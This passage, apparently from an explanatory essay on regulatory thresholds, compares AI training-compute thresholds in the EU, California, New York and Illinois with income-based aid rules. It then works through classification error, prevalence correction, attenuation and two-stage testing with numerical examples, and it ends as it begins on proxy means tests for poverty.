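# How Well Regulatory Thresholds Track What They Are Meant to Measure

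## Why rules use measurable stand-ins, and which ones AI law uses

A regulatory threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a rule starts or stops applying. Governments set thresholds on household income to decide who gets aid, on a bank's total assets to decide which banks face stricter supervision, and, since 2023, on the amount of computation used to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model to decide which developers take on safety duties. Lawmakers want these rules to cover poor families, banks whose failure would hurt everybody else, and AI models that could do great damage. They cannot measure poverty or danger directly, so they use quantities they can measure as stand-ins.

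Suppose a town gives free school meals to children from households with an income below $30,000 a year. One household earns $30,200, pays for a grandmother's care, and runs short of food by the end of most months. Its children have to pay for their meals, while the children next door eat free because their family earns $29,800, even though that family owns its house outright and eats well.

Suppose a developer trains an AI model with 9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. This is just under the threshold in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which by default places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A second developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations but has worse data and methods, so the first model may still be better at breaking into computer systems. Unless the European Commission intervenes, only the second developer has to test its model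 for serious risks and report to the Commission.

Both cases have the same three parts. The *target* is the quantity or status that the rule is meant to act on, which is hunger or poverty in one case and dangerous capability in the other. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity used in its place, here income and computation. The *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which the rule starts or stops applying.

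### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can wrongly exclude a true target, such as the hungry household, or include a case that isn't one, such as the comfortable neighbours. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, 100 are poor and an income line selects 120.

| | Poor (true target) | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the line | 70 (correct) | 50 (wrongly included) | 120 |
| Left out by the line | 30 (wrongly excluded) | 850 (correct) | 880 |
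| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Exclusion error* is the share of true targets that the threshold leaves out, here 30 of 100 poor households, or 30%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true targets that it catches, here the other 70%. *Inclusion error* is the share of selected cases that are not true targets, here 50 of 120, or about 42%. *Specificity* is the share of non-targets that the threshold leaves out, here 850 of 900, or about 94%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true targets, 10% in this town.

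The two error rates have different denominators and are easy to confuse. This line correctly leaves out 94% of the households that are not poor, but two in five of the households it selects are not poor either, because poor households are a small share of the total.

Filling in such a table requires observing the target, at least for a sample. For poverty this is expensive but possible, because surveyors can visit homes and record what people eat, spend and own. For AI models the columns themselves are uncertain. Capability, meaning what a model can do, has to be estimated from tests. A model that has caused no disaster so far may be harmless, or safeguards or luck may have prevented one. Any error rate for an AI threshold therefore depends on a prior decision about what counts as a dangerous model.

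### Why lawmakers accept a stand-in

Lawmakers mostly rely on proxies, even though proxies can misclassify, because measuring the target directly is often impractical. Having caseworkers judge every family's need in person would cost more than many aid programmes could afford, and two caseworkers would often disagree. A number on a tax return costs little to check, and any two caseworkers would read the same figure.

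*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the fullest case for using computation as a regulatory measure for AI. They list six useful features. Computation tracks risk, is easy to calculate, and is hard for developers to get around. Developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing capacity, can check it. It also rises with cost, so a threshold based on it spares small firms. They concede that model capability is the better proxy for risk, but evaluators can't test a model until it exists, and by then the developer has paid for the training and may be about to release the product.

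California's legislators wrote much the same preferences into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a statute on the most advanced AI models, requires a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether a developer can know before training if the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. These criteria concern legal certainty. A company planning a large training run can multiply chips by weeks to learn its legal position in advance, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late for that.

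Four of Heim and Koessler's six features (easy to calculate, known early, open to outside checks, proportional to cost), however, would hold even if computation had no connection with danger. The claim that developers cannot easily get around the measure depends on the remaining feature, that computation tracks risk, because it assumes that a developer who cuts computation to stay under the threshold will end up with a weaker model. The argument for the proxy therefore depends on whether computation tracks risk, which is an empirical question.

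### What training compute is

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, by exposing it to large amounts of data. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled.

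Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly a thousand such chips running for a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and roughly ten thousand to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Real training runs need more chips than this, because chips rarely work at their rated speed. Deciding which operations to count, such as whether to include later rounds of training, is harder than the definition suggests.

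### From compute to harm

A compute threshold relies on the inferences that more compute gives more general capability, that more general capability brings dangerous capability, and that dangerous capability leads to harm. Each inference needs its own evidence.

*From compute to general capability.* Researchers have found regular mathematical relations, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Loss falls smoothly as compute, data and the number of parameters rise together. Ability at concrete tasks also rises, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. Small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives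 no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a jump even when the underlying skill grew gradually. The paper answers that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. If abilities do arrive suddenly, a threshold that lawmakers choose by looking at smaller models could end up on the wrong side of a jump.

The argument for linking general capability to dangerous capability is that many skills are dual-use. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a programmer repair them or an intruder exploit them. But Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may give little cause for concern, while some low-compute models could be seriously dangerous. They expect other laws, aimed at more specialised systems, to cover some of these dangerous low-compute models.

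*From dangerous capability to harm.* This step depends on people as much as on the model: who has access, what safeguards the developer has built, how many people want to do harm, and how well hospitals or network operators can defend themselves. Capability and risk therefore need separate words. California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control.

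Heim and Koessler add that more capable models can also do harm that nobody intends. People use these models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures cause more damage.

Researchers have by far the most data on the link from compute to general capability, because compute estimates and test scores exist for many models. Even a strong correlation there would not show that the other links in the chain hold, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They conclude that a threshold should act as an initial filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and obliges its developer to examine it, while closer tests determine what safeguards it needs. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and paperwork, and the tests can then clear it. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold,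 the filter triggers no further tests, so a regulator who uses compute this way should worry more about exclusion error.

### The lines in AI law

Compute thresholds first appeared in binding AI rules in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. It required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they secured them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The EU adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2024, and three US states have since adopted 10^26.

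| Rule | Compute line | What follows above the line | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, reports on security and red-teaming | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider can contest | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | 10^23 FLOP | Sign that a model is general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | Guide value, not part of the Act |
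| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with the same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with the same revenue test, plus independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

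The Act's first revision left the EU figure unchanged. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model with such capabilities counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

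The Act has a remedy for each kind of error. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. One of these criteria also uses a threshold on a proxy. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act. How well the remedies work depends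 on how often they are used, and the Commission can designate a model only if it notices it.

The lower European figure, 10^23, is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Tech Jack Solutions describes it as a classification line for models that can generate language and judges that most capable commercial language models already exceed it. It therefore does little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

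The California, New York and Illinois laws share one template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's statute, as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. New York's governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that its compute and revenue figures match the other two states'. Illinois's main addition is a set of audits, which begin in 2028 in the version that passed the state senate,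 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three states add a second proxy. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes New York's earlier test, which covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revenue test replaced it. Under the revenue test, a company with rich investors and few customers could train one of the largest models in the world and have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable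 proxy for the ability to bear a regulatory burden but a poor one for danger, and a rule that covers only developers who meet both tests will miss more dangerous models than one that uses the compute threshold alone.

California's legislators seem to have knowingly accepted exclusion error. They acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier (the most advanced models of the day), may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The EU can designate single models, but the California and New York definitions have no equivalent provision, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside them until legislators change the number.

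### A fixed number and a moving target

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. In ordinary speech, the term might instead mean the ability to do some particular dangerous thing. Because the Act's definition ranks models against each other, a model can lose its high-impact status without changing, simply because other developers have released something better. The Act uses a fixed number as a stand-in for this rank. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", but the number stays the same between amendments even as the most advanced models improve.

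California's statute contains both kinds of target. The levels of harm it describes, 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage, are fixed. It also sets a relative target by instructing the department to recommend changes in a yearly review so that "frontier model" continues to apply to models at the frontier.

A hypothetical example shows how far these targets can diverge. In the first year, eight models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and they are also the eight most capable models. The threshold therefore selects the right models whether its target is a capability rank or a fixed level of capability. Four years later, a hundred models exceed it, and the twelve best used a hundred times as much compute. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved so much that a developer can match the original eight with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the target is a rank, 88 of the hundred models are wrongly included, which is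 a reason to raise the threshold. If the target is a fixed level, all hundred belong, since they are at least as capable as the original eight, but the threshold should be lowered to include equally capable models trained with between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler describe pressures in both directions and leave the choice open. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time, which gets harder as algorithms improve. Their advice suits what compute can do and fits the wording of the Act. It fits less well with the fear behind these laws, because a model that could help somebody build a weapon in its first year can still do so in its fifth, whatever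 its rank, unless defences have improved.

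## Theory: how classification errors arise and spread

Any proxy will misclassify some cases, whether lawmakers are targeting a rank or a fixed level of danger. Statisticians, engineers and epidemiologists have worked out how such errors arise and how they affect later decisions, mostly for medical tests and manufactured goods. Their results apply to any rule triggered when a number passes a threshold, but each result depends on assumptions that can easily fail.

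### The proxy as target plus noise

Suppose each case has a true value *Y*, such as how badly a household needs help, and counts as a true target if *Y* is at or above some level. Nobody observes *Y*. The regulator observes a proxy *X* and selects every case in which *X* is at or above the threshold. The simplest model of the connection is

*X* = *Y* + *E*

where *E* is noise, meaning everything that makes the proxy differ from the target. (To fit income into this form, convert it to the same scale as need and turn it upside down, since a low income signals a high need.) OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology for people who check goods and instruments against set limits, starts from the same idea. The inspector has a measured value, the true value differs from it by an unknown amount, and a decision to accept or reject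 the item is a bet on where the true value lies.

Errors enter this model in four ways. The first is that the proxy may correlate only weakly with the target. When income is the proxy for need, for example, a household that pays for a grandmother's care needs more help than others with the same income. Perfect tax records would not solve this, because the income figure is correct but still a poor guide to need. If the noise is unrelated to the target and its standard deviation is a third of the target's, the correlation between proxy and target is about 0.95. If the standard deviations are equal, it drops to about 0.7.

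Officials may also measure the proxy badly. A family may leave cash earnings off its tax return, or an outsider may have to guess how long a developer ran its chips. These errors add more noise, but audits and better records can reduce it.

A threshold can be set at the wrong level. Suppose families start to go hungry when their income falls below $33,000, but the law sets the threshold at $30,000. Even without noise, the rule wrongly excludes every hungry family between the two figures. Moving the threshold to $33,000 would eliminate this error, but no threshold can eliminate the errors that noise causes.

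Finally, a well-placed threshold can become inaccurate as the relation between proxy and target changes. For example, $30,000 buys less food as prices rise, and the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. A single correction won't last, so somebody has to keep re-estimating the relation.

The model also assumes that nobody adjusts their behavior to the threshold. Firms that deliberately stay just below it break this assumption, because their noise depends on where the threshold is set.

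### Why errors gather near the line

Suppose the noise in the income rule follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2,000. A family whose true need corresponds to an income almost exactly at the $30,000 line has a 50% chance of being misclassified. The chance falls to 31% if that income is $1,000 from the line, 16% at $2,000, and about 2% at $4,000. OIML likewise gives 50% as the worst case for a measured value very close to the limit when the uncertainty is symmetrical with a single peak.

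The number of errors also depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. If a factory rarely makes parts close to the legal limit, its inspectors will make few errors, even with crude instruments. Similarly, an income threshold will misclassify more families when it falls in the middle of the distribution, where incomes are concentrated, than when it falls in a sparse tail.

Errors cluster near the line only when the proxy is good. A weak proxy is noisy enough to put cases far from the line on the wrong side too. A few very large errors have the same effect. An income rule, for example, will include a family with no taxable income and a fortune in property, even though the family's actual means put it far from the line.

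### Moving the line

Take 1,000 cases, of which 2% are true targets, and a rule with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

| | True target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Left out | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The rule selects 116 cases, including 18 of the 20 targets, so only 15.5% of the selected cases are targets. The low base rate is again the reason, since there are 49 non-targets for every target.

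The regulator could try to improve this by moving the threshold. The results depend on how the proxy's values are distributed. Those below assume two bell curves of equal width, one for targets and one for non-targets.

| Position of the line | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases selected | True targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 96% | 80% | 215 | 19 (9%) |
| Original | 90% | 90% | 116 | 18 (15.5%) |
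| Higher | 82% | 95% | 65 | 16 (25%) |

Lowering the threshold catches about one more target but adds 98 non-targets. Raising it removes 49 non-targets but loses one or two targets. As OIML notes, for a given population and instrument, changing the limit to reduce one risk increases the other. Only a better proxy can reduce both. With 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the rule would select 68 cases, 19 of them true targets.

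Some authorities deliberately set the enforcement threshold away from the legal limit. OIML gives the example of police who enforce a limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A driver doing 104 km/h will then escape a ticket more than nine times in ten. The police accept a lot of exclusion error because they don't want to take an innocent driver to court. A regulator who worries more about missing the cases a rule targets would move the threshold in the other direction.

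The share of selected cases that are true targets also changes when the base rate changes, even if the rule stays the same. If 10% of the 1,000 cases were targets, the same rule would select 90 targets and 90 non-targets, and a selected case would have a 50% chance of being a target instead of 15.5%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula for updating such probabilities. The formula assumes that the base rate has changed but the characteristics of targets and non-targets have not. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, that assumption fails for a compute rule, and the formula gives wrong answers.

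### The cost rule

To choose a point on this trade-off, a regulator has to decide how bad each mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly including a case (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of wrongly excluding one (a false negative). Let *p* be the probability that a particular case is a true target, given what the regulator knows about it. Including the case is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of including it is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of excluding it is *p* × C_FN. Including it is therefore cheaper when

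(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion are equally bad, the regulator should include any case that is more likely than not to be a target. If wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the regulator should include any case with more than a 10% chance of being a target. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. So it can be right to treat a case as a target even when it probably isn't one. Elkan mentions a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

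In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the regulator knows only which side of the line each case is on. A selected case has a 15.5% chance of being a target, and a case left out has a chance of 2 in 884, or 0.2%. The rule makes sense if a wrongful exclusion does between about 5 and 441 times as much harm as a wrongful inclusion. Below that range the regulator would do better to select no cases, and above it to select every case. Because the range is wide, people who disagree strongly about the relative harm of the two errors could still support the same line.

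The formula is simple, but it is easy to put the wrong costs into it. Elkan found a mistake in the cost table of a well-known dataset of German loans, which gave a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. The bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so the two costs were measured from different baselines.

A regulator could make a similar mistake with AI models. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million, that a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm, and that testing would prevent a tenth of that harm. Wrongly excluding the dangerous model allows $10 million of preventable harm but saves the $1 million test, so C_FN is $9 million and the cut-off is 10%. A regulator who enters the full $100 million as C_FN gets a cut-off of about 1%, which is ten times too low. C_FN should include only the harm that the rule would have prevented, less the cost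 of applying it, so a rule that prevents little harm should cover few cases.

The rule also needs *p* to be calibrated, meaning that among cases with *p* = 10%, one in ten is a target. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. Training compute is such a score. A regulator who knows that one model took 10^26 operations to train and another took 10^25 knows which is bigger, but not what share of models at either size is dangerous. Without that share, the rule cannot turn a view about costs into a threshold in operations.

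The harm done by a misclassification can also differ from case to case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this by giving each case its own cut-off. The revenue test in the American state laws is a rough version of this approach. It accounts only for the greater burden of including a small firm, while the harm from missing a dangerous model stays the same.

### Counts: why the number selected is a bad estimate

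People easily mistake the number of cases above a line for the number of targets. An agency publishes how many families qualify for a programme, and journalists report it as the number of poor families. In the example, the rule selects 11.6% of cases but only 2% are targets, so a reader who took the selected share for the base rate would overestimate it by a factor of almost six.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warned against this use of medical test results and supplied a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and *f* for the flagged share, meaning the share of cases that the rule selects. That share consists of correctly flagged targets and wrongly flagged non-targets:

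*f* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (*f* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.016 / 0.8, which is 2%. The correction recovers the right total, but it doesn't show which of the 116 selected cases are the targets.

The first equation also shows why the flagged share is a poor guide to trends in the base rate. If the base rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the flagged share would rise only from 11.6% to 13.2%. If the base rate fell to zero, the rule would still flag 10% of cases. An official who watched only the flagged share might miss either change.

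The correction is undefined when Se + Sp = 1, because its denominator is zero. The rule then flags targets and non-targets at the same rate, so the flagged share does not depend on the base rate.

Uncertainty about the error rates is a more common difficulty. If the analyst in the example assumes a specificity of 91% instead of 90%, the corrected base rate becomes 3.2%. At 89% it becomes 0.8%, and at 88% it is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat such an impossible result as useful evidence that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

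Rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa illustrate the correction. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no infections to a prevalence well above the uncorrected 5.3%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated in a separate study from only 32 uninfected women. When targets are rare, a good correction needs a large validation sample of non-targets.

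The error rates must also apply to the population being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It estimated a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% from a check of 164 pairs, then used those rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were constant throughout. If pairs in the larger set were harder to judge, the corrected figures would be inaccurate, and the error would not be visible in the calculation. Where error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating them separately and correcting each group with its own rates.

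The problem is worst when targets are very rare. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a rule must exclude about 99.9% of non-targets for even half of the cases it selects to be true targets. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, describes corrected counts at base rates this low as meaningless. It applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, where the apparent prevalence is about a thousand times higher. If catastrophically dangerous AI models are that rare, estimating their number from a compute list runs into the same problem.

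### Comparisons: why differences shrink

People also ask whether banks above an asset threshold fail more often than those below it, or whether AI models above a compute threshold cause more incidents. Suppose that in the example true targets each cause 50 incidents a year on average and other cases each cause 10, a true gap of 40. The 116 flagged cases, mostly non-targets, average 16.2 incidents, and the 884 unflagged cases average 10.1. The measured gap is therefore about 6, and a reader might conclude that targets are hardly worse than other cases.

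To see where this comes from, let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged cases that are true targets, and NPV (negative predictive value) the share of unflagged cases that are not. If *A* is the average outcome among targets and *B* the average among non-targets, then

flagged average = PPV × *A* + (1 − PPV) × *B*

unflagged average = (1 − NPV) × *A* + NPV × *B*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

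measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*A* − *B*).

In the example, PPV is 0.155 and NPV is 0.998, so the factor is about 0.15, and multiplying it by 40 gives about 6. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, established this shrinkage, which statisticians call attenuation. It is worst when targets are rare. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formulas that link PPV and NPV to the base rate. By these formulas, if half of all cases were targets, the same rule would have a PPV and an NPV of 0.9, and the factor would be 0.8.

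Collecting more data does not remove the bias that classification errors cause, and it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Using the model's labels, he estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs. After he corrected the labels, the figure was about 15%. He then drew 200 new samples from the data, each as large as the original, and the usual 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected estimate missed the true figure every time.

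The attenuation formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that missed targets resemble the targets the rule catches, and wrongly included cases resemble other non-targets. Farahat shows what happens otherwise. Let D1 be the average outcome of caught targets minus that of missed targets, and D0 the average outcome of wrongly included cases minus that of correctly excluded ones. The measured gap is then

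(PPV + NPV − 1) × (*A* − *B*) + k1 × D1 + k0 × D0

with the weights

k1 = PPV × (1 − Se) + (1 − NPV) × Se

k0 = (1 − PPV) × Sp + NPV × (1 − Sp).

In the example, k1 is 0.02, but k0 is 0.86 because wrongly included cases make up most of the flagged group. If those 98 cases average ten more incidents than the other non-targets, the measured gap rises from about 6 to about 15. If they average ten fewer, the gap falls to about −2, so the flagged group looks safer than the rest even though true targets are five times as harmful as other cases.

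In Farahat's own data, by contrast, the bias comes from the missed targets. The language model rarely labelled a job as remote when it wasn't, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to miss those that mentioned remote work late in a long advertisement. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. Farahat calculates that the bias would have been about two thirds smaller if the same number of misses had occurred at random. These results come from one dataset and one fairly small model, and Farahat shows that when errors are random and targets are rare, wrongly included cases usually matter more than missed ones.

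Errors near a threshold are seldom random with respect to the outcome. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that people close to a boundary are the most likely to be put in the wrong category, so the errors depend on the outcome even if the noise in the original measurement does not. When an income rule misclassifies families, the comfortable families it includes are probably less comfortable than most, and the poor families it excludes are probably less poor than most. The measured gap between the groups therefore shrinks less than the attenuation formula predicts. The formula works better for a status such as infected or not infected than for categories made by dividing a continuous scale.

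A rule may also change the outcome. If safety duties prevent ten incidents a year for every flagged case in the example, the flagged group will have about four fewer incidents than the unflagged group. An analyst could mistake this effect of the duties for evidence that the threshold selects harmless cases. Comparing the groups before the duties begin avoids this mistake.

The choice of threshold also affects the comparison between the groups on either side of it. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* gives the example of body-mass index and heart attacks, where splitting people at an index of 25 produces a different estimate of risk than splitting them at 30, though the underlying relation is the same. Two countries with different size thresholds can therefore report different gaps in danger between regulated and unregulated firms, even if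 size relates to danger in the same way in both.

An analyst who drops the threshold and uses the proxy as a continuous number still faces attenuation, meaning that noise in the measured input flattens the estimated slope between input and outcome. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope shrinks by 1% if the noise is a tenth as large as the input's spread, by 10% if it is a third as large, and by half if the two are equal. Noise in the outcome scatters the points but does not change the slope on average. Rough guesses of training compute would therefore make the link between compute and test scores look weaker than it is, while random error in the scores would not bias the slope.

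### Sequences: what a second test can and cannot repair

Retesting the selected cases with a more accurate test can remove many of the non-targets above the line. Suppose the second test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors among both targets and non-targets. Of the 116 cases selected by the first test, an average of 16.2 of the 18 targets and 4.9 of the 98 non-targets would remain. This would raise the share of true targets among the selected cases from 15.5% to about 77%.

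But overall sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 81%, which is 90% of 90%. The two targets below the original line never take the second test, so even a perfect second test could not raise overall sensitivity above 90%. This one misses another 1.8 of the remaining 18.

| Design | Cases that take the second test | Cases finally selected | True targets among them | Targets missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
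| Original line alone | 0 | 116 | 18 (15.5%) | 2 |
| Original line, then second test | 116 | 21 | 16.2 (77%) | 3.8 |
| Lower line, then second test | 215 | 27 | 17.2 (64%) | 2.8 |
| Select if either test is positive | 884 | 162 | 19.8 (12%) | 0.2 |

With the same figures as before, lowering the first line almost doubles the number of second tests and catches an additional one in twenty targets. That is worthwhile if the second test takes little effort and missing a target does serious harm. Anyone who uses a proxy as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose for compute, therefore has a reason to set the first line lower than they would if it were the only test. Selecting every case that fails either test misses almost no targets, but someone then has to test the 884 cases below the line, which defeats the purpose of using an easily measured proxy.

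OIML describes a real two-stage procedure for testing farm animals for the steroid nandrolone. The substance occurs naturally in some animals, so the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre rather than zero. The laboratory in the example sends a sample for a confirmation test only if the first reading is at least 2.37, the level at which it is 95% sure that the true level exceeds the limit. This avoids many unnecessary confirmation tests, but a sample with a true level of 2.2, which is over the limit, is sent for confirmation only about one time in five. If the confirmation test is accurate, the laboratory could use a lower cutoff for the first test.

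The gain from 15.5% to 77% depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. If half of the 98 wrongly selected cases also pass the second test, because both tests respond to the same misleading feature, the final list contains 49 non-targets and 16.2 targets, so only about a quarter of the selected cases are targets. Such overlap is likely when the errors come from borderline cases, since a case close to one threshold is often close to the other. Overlap among the missed targets, however, reduces the loss of sensitivity. If the second test would miss the same targets that the first test missed, overall sensitivity stays nearer to 90% than to 81%.

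A regulator who evaluates the procedure from the second test's records will overrate it, because targets below the first line don't appear in them. Nine out of ten targets in those records passed correctly. Finding the missing targets requires testing unflagged cases, but only two of the 884 unflagged cases are targets, so a random check of 100 would miss both nearly four times in five. A check of 100 flagged cases would give a good estimate of inclusion error, which is probably why people check flagged cases much more often. Farahat's solution is to sample both flagged and unflagged cases, and to sample the unflagged ones most heavily where targets are most likely.

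## Validation studies and field experiments: poverty tests and school meals

Poverty is one of the few targets for which researchers have checked both the cases a rule selects and those it leaves out. They survey the consumption of a few thousand households (what each one ate, bought and grew) and count how often a cheaper proxy misclassifies them.

### How a proxy means test works

Agencies in rich countries can look up a family's income on its tax return, but few poor countries have such records. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) cites figures showing that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to owe income tax, so their governments don't know what they earn. Governments can't rely on asking people, who can understate an income that nobody can verify. Many therefore use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's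 consumption from things a visitor can see.

Officials start with an existing survey that recorded both consumption and visible traits, such as the material of the walls, the number of children and whether the family owns a motorbike. They prefer a survey that somebody carried out for research, because the families in it had no aid to gain by lying. They then run a regression, a calculation that finds the weight for each trait that best predicts consumption. A very small version might give this formula for monthly consumption per person:

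predicted consumption = $60 + $15 (brick walls) + $25 (motorbike) − $8 × (number of children)

Government workers then go door to door and record the same traits for every household that might be poor. A family with brick walls, no motorbike and three children scores $60 + $15 − $24, or $51. If the cut-off is $55, this family gets aid, although nobody has measured its consumption.

Real formulas are longer. Hanna and Olken used 82 variables and survey data on 263,705 households for Indonesia, and 72 variables and data on 46,305 households for Peru. They estimated the weights on a random half of each sample and tested them on the other half, because a formula fits the data that produced it better than new data. The traits explained 53 to 66 percent of the variation in consumption between households (an R² of 0.53 to 0.66), which left between a third and a half unexplained.

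### Why the test misses the poorest

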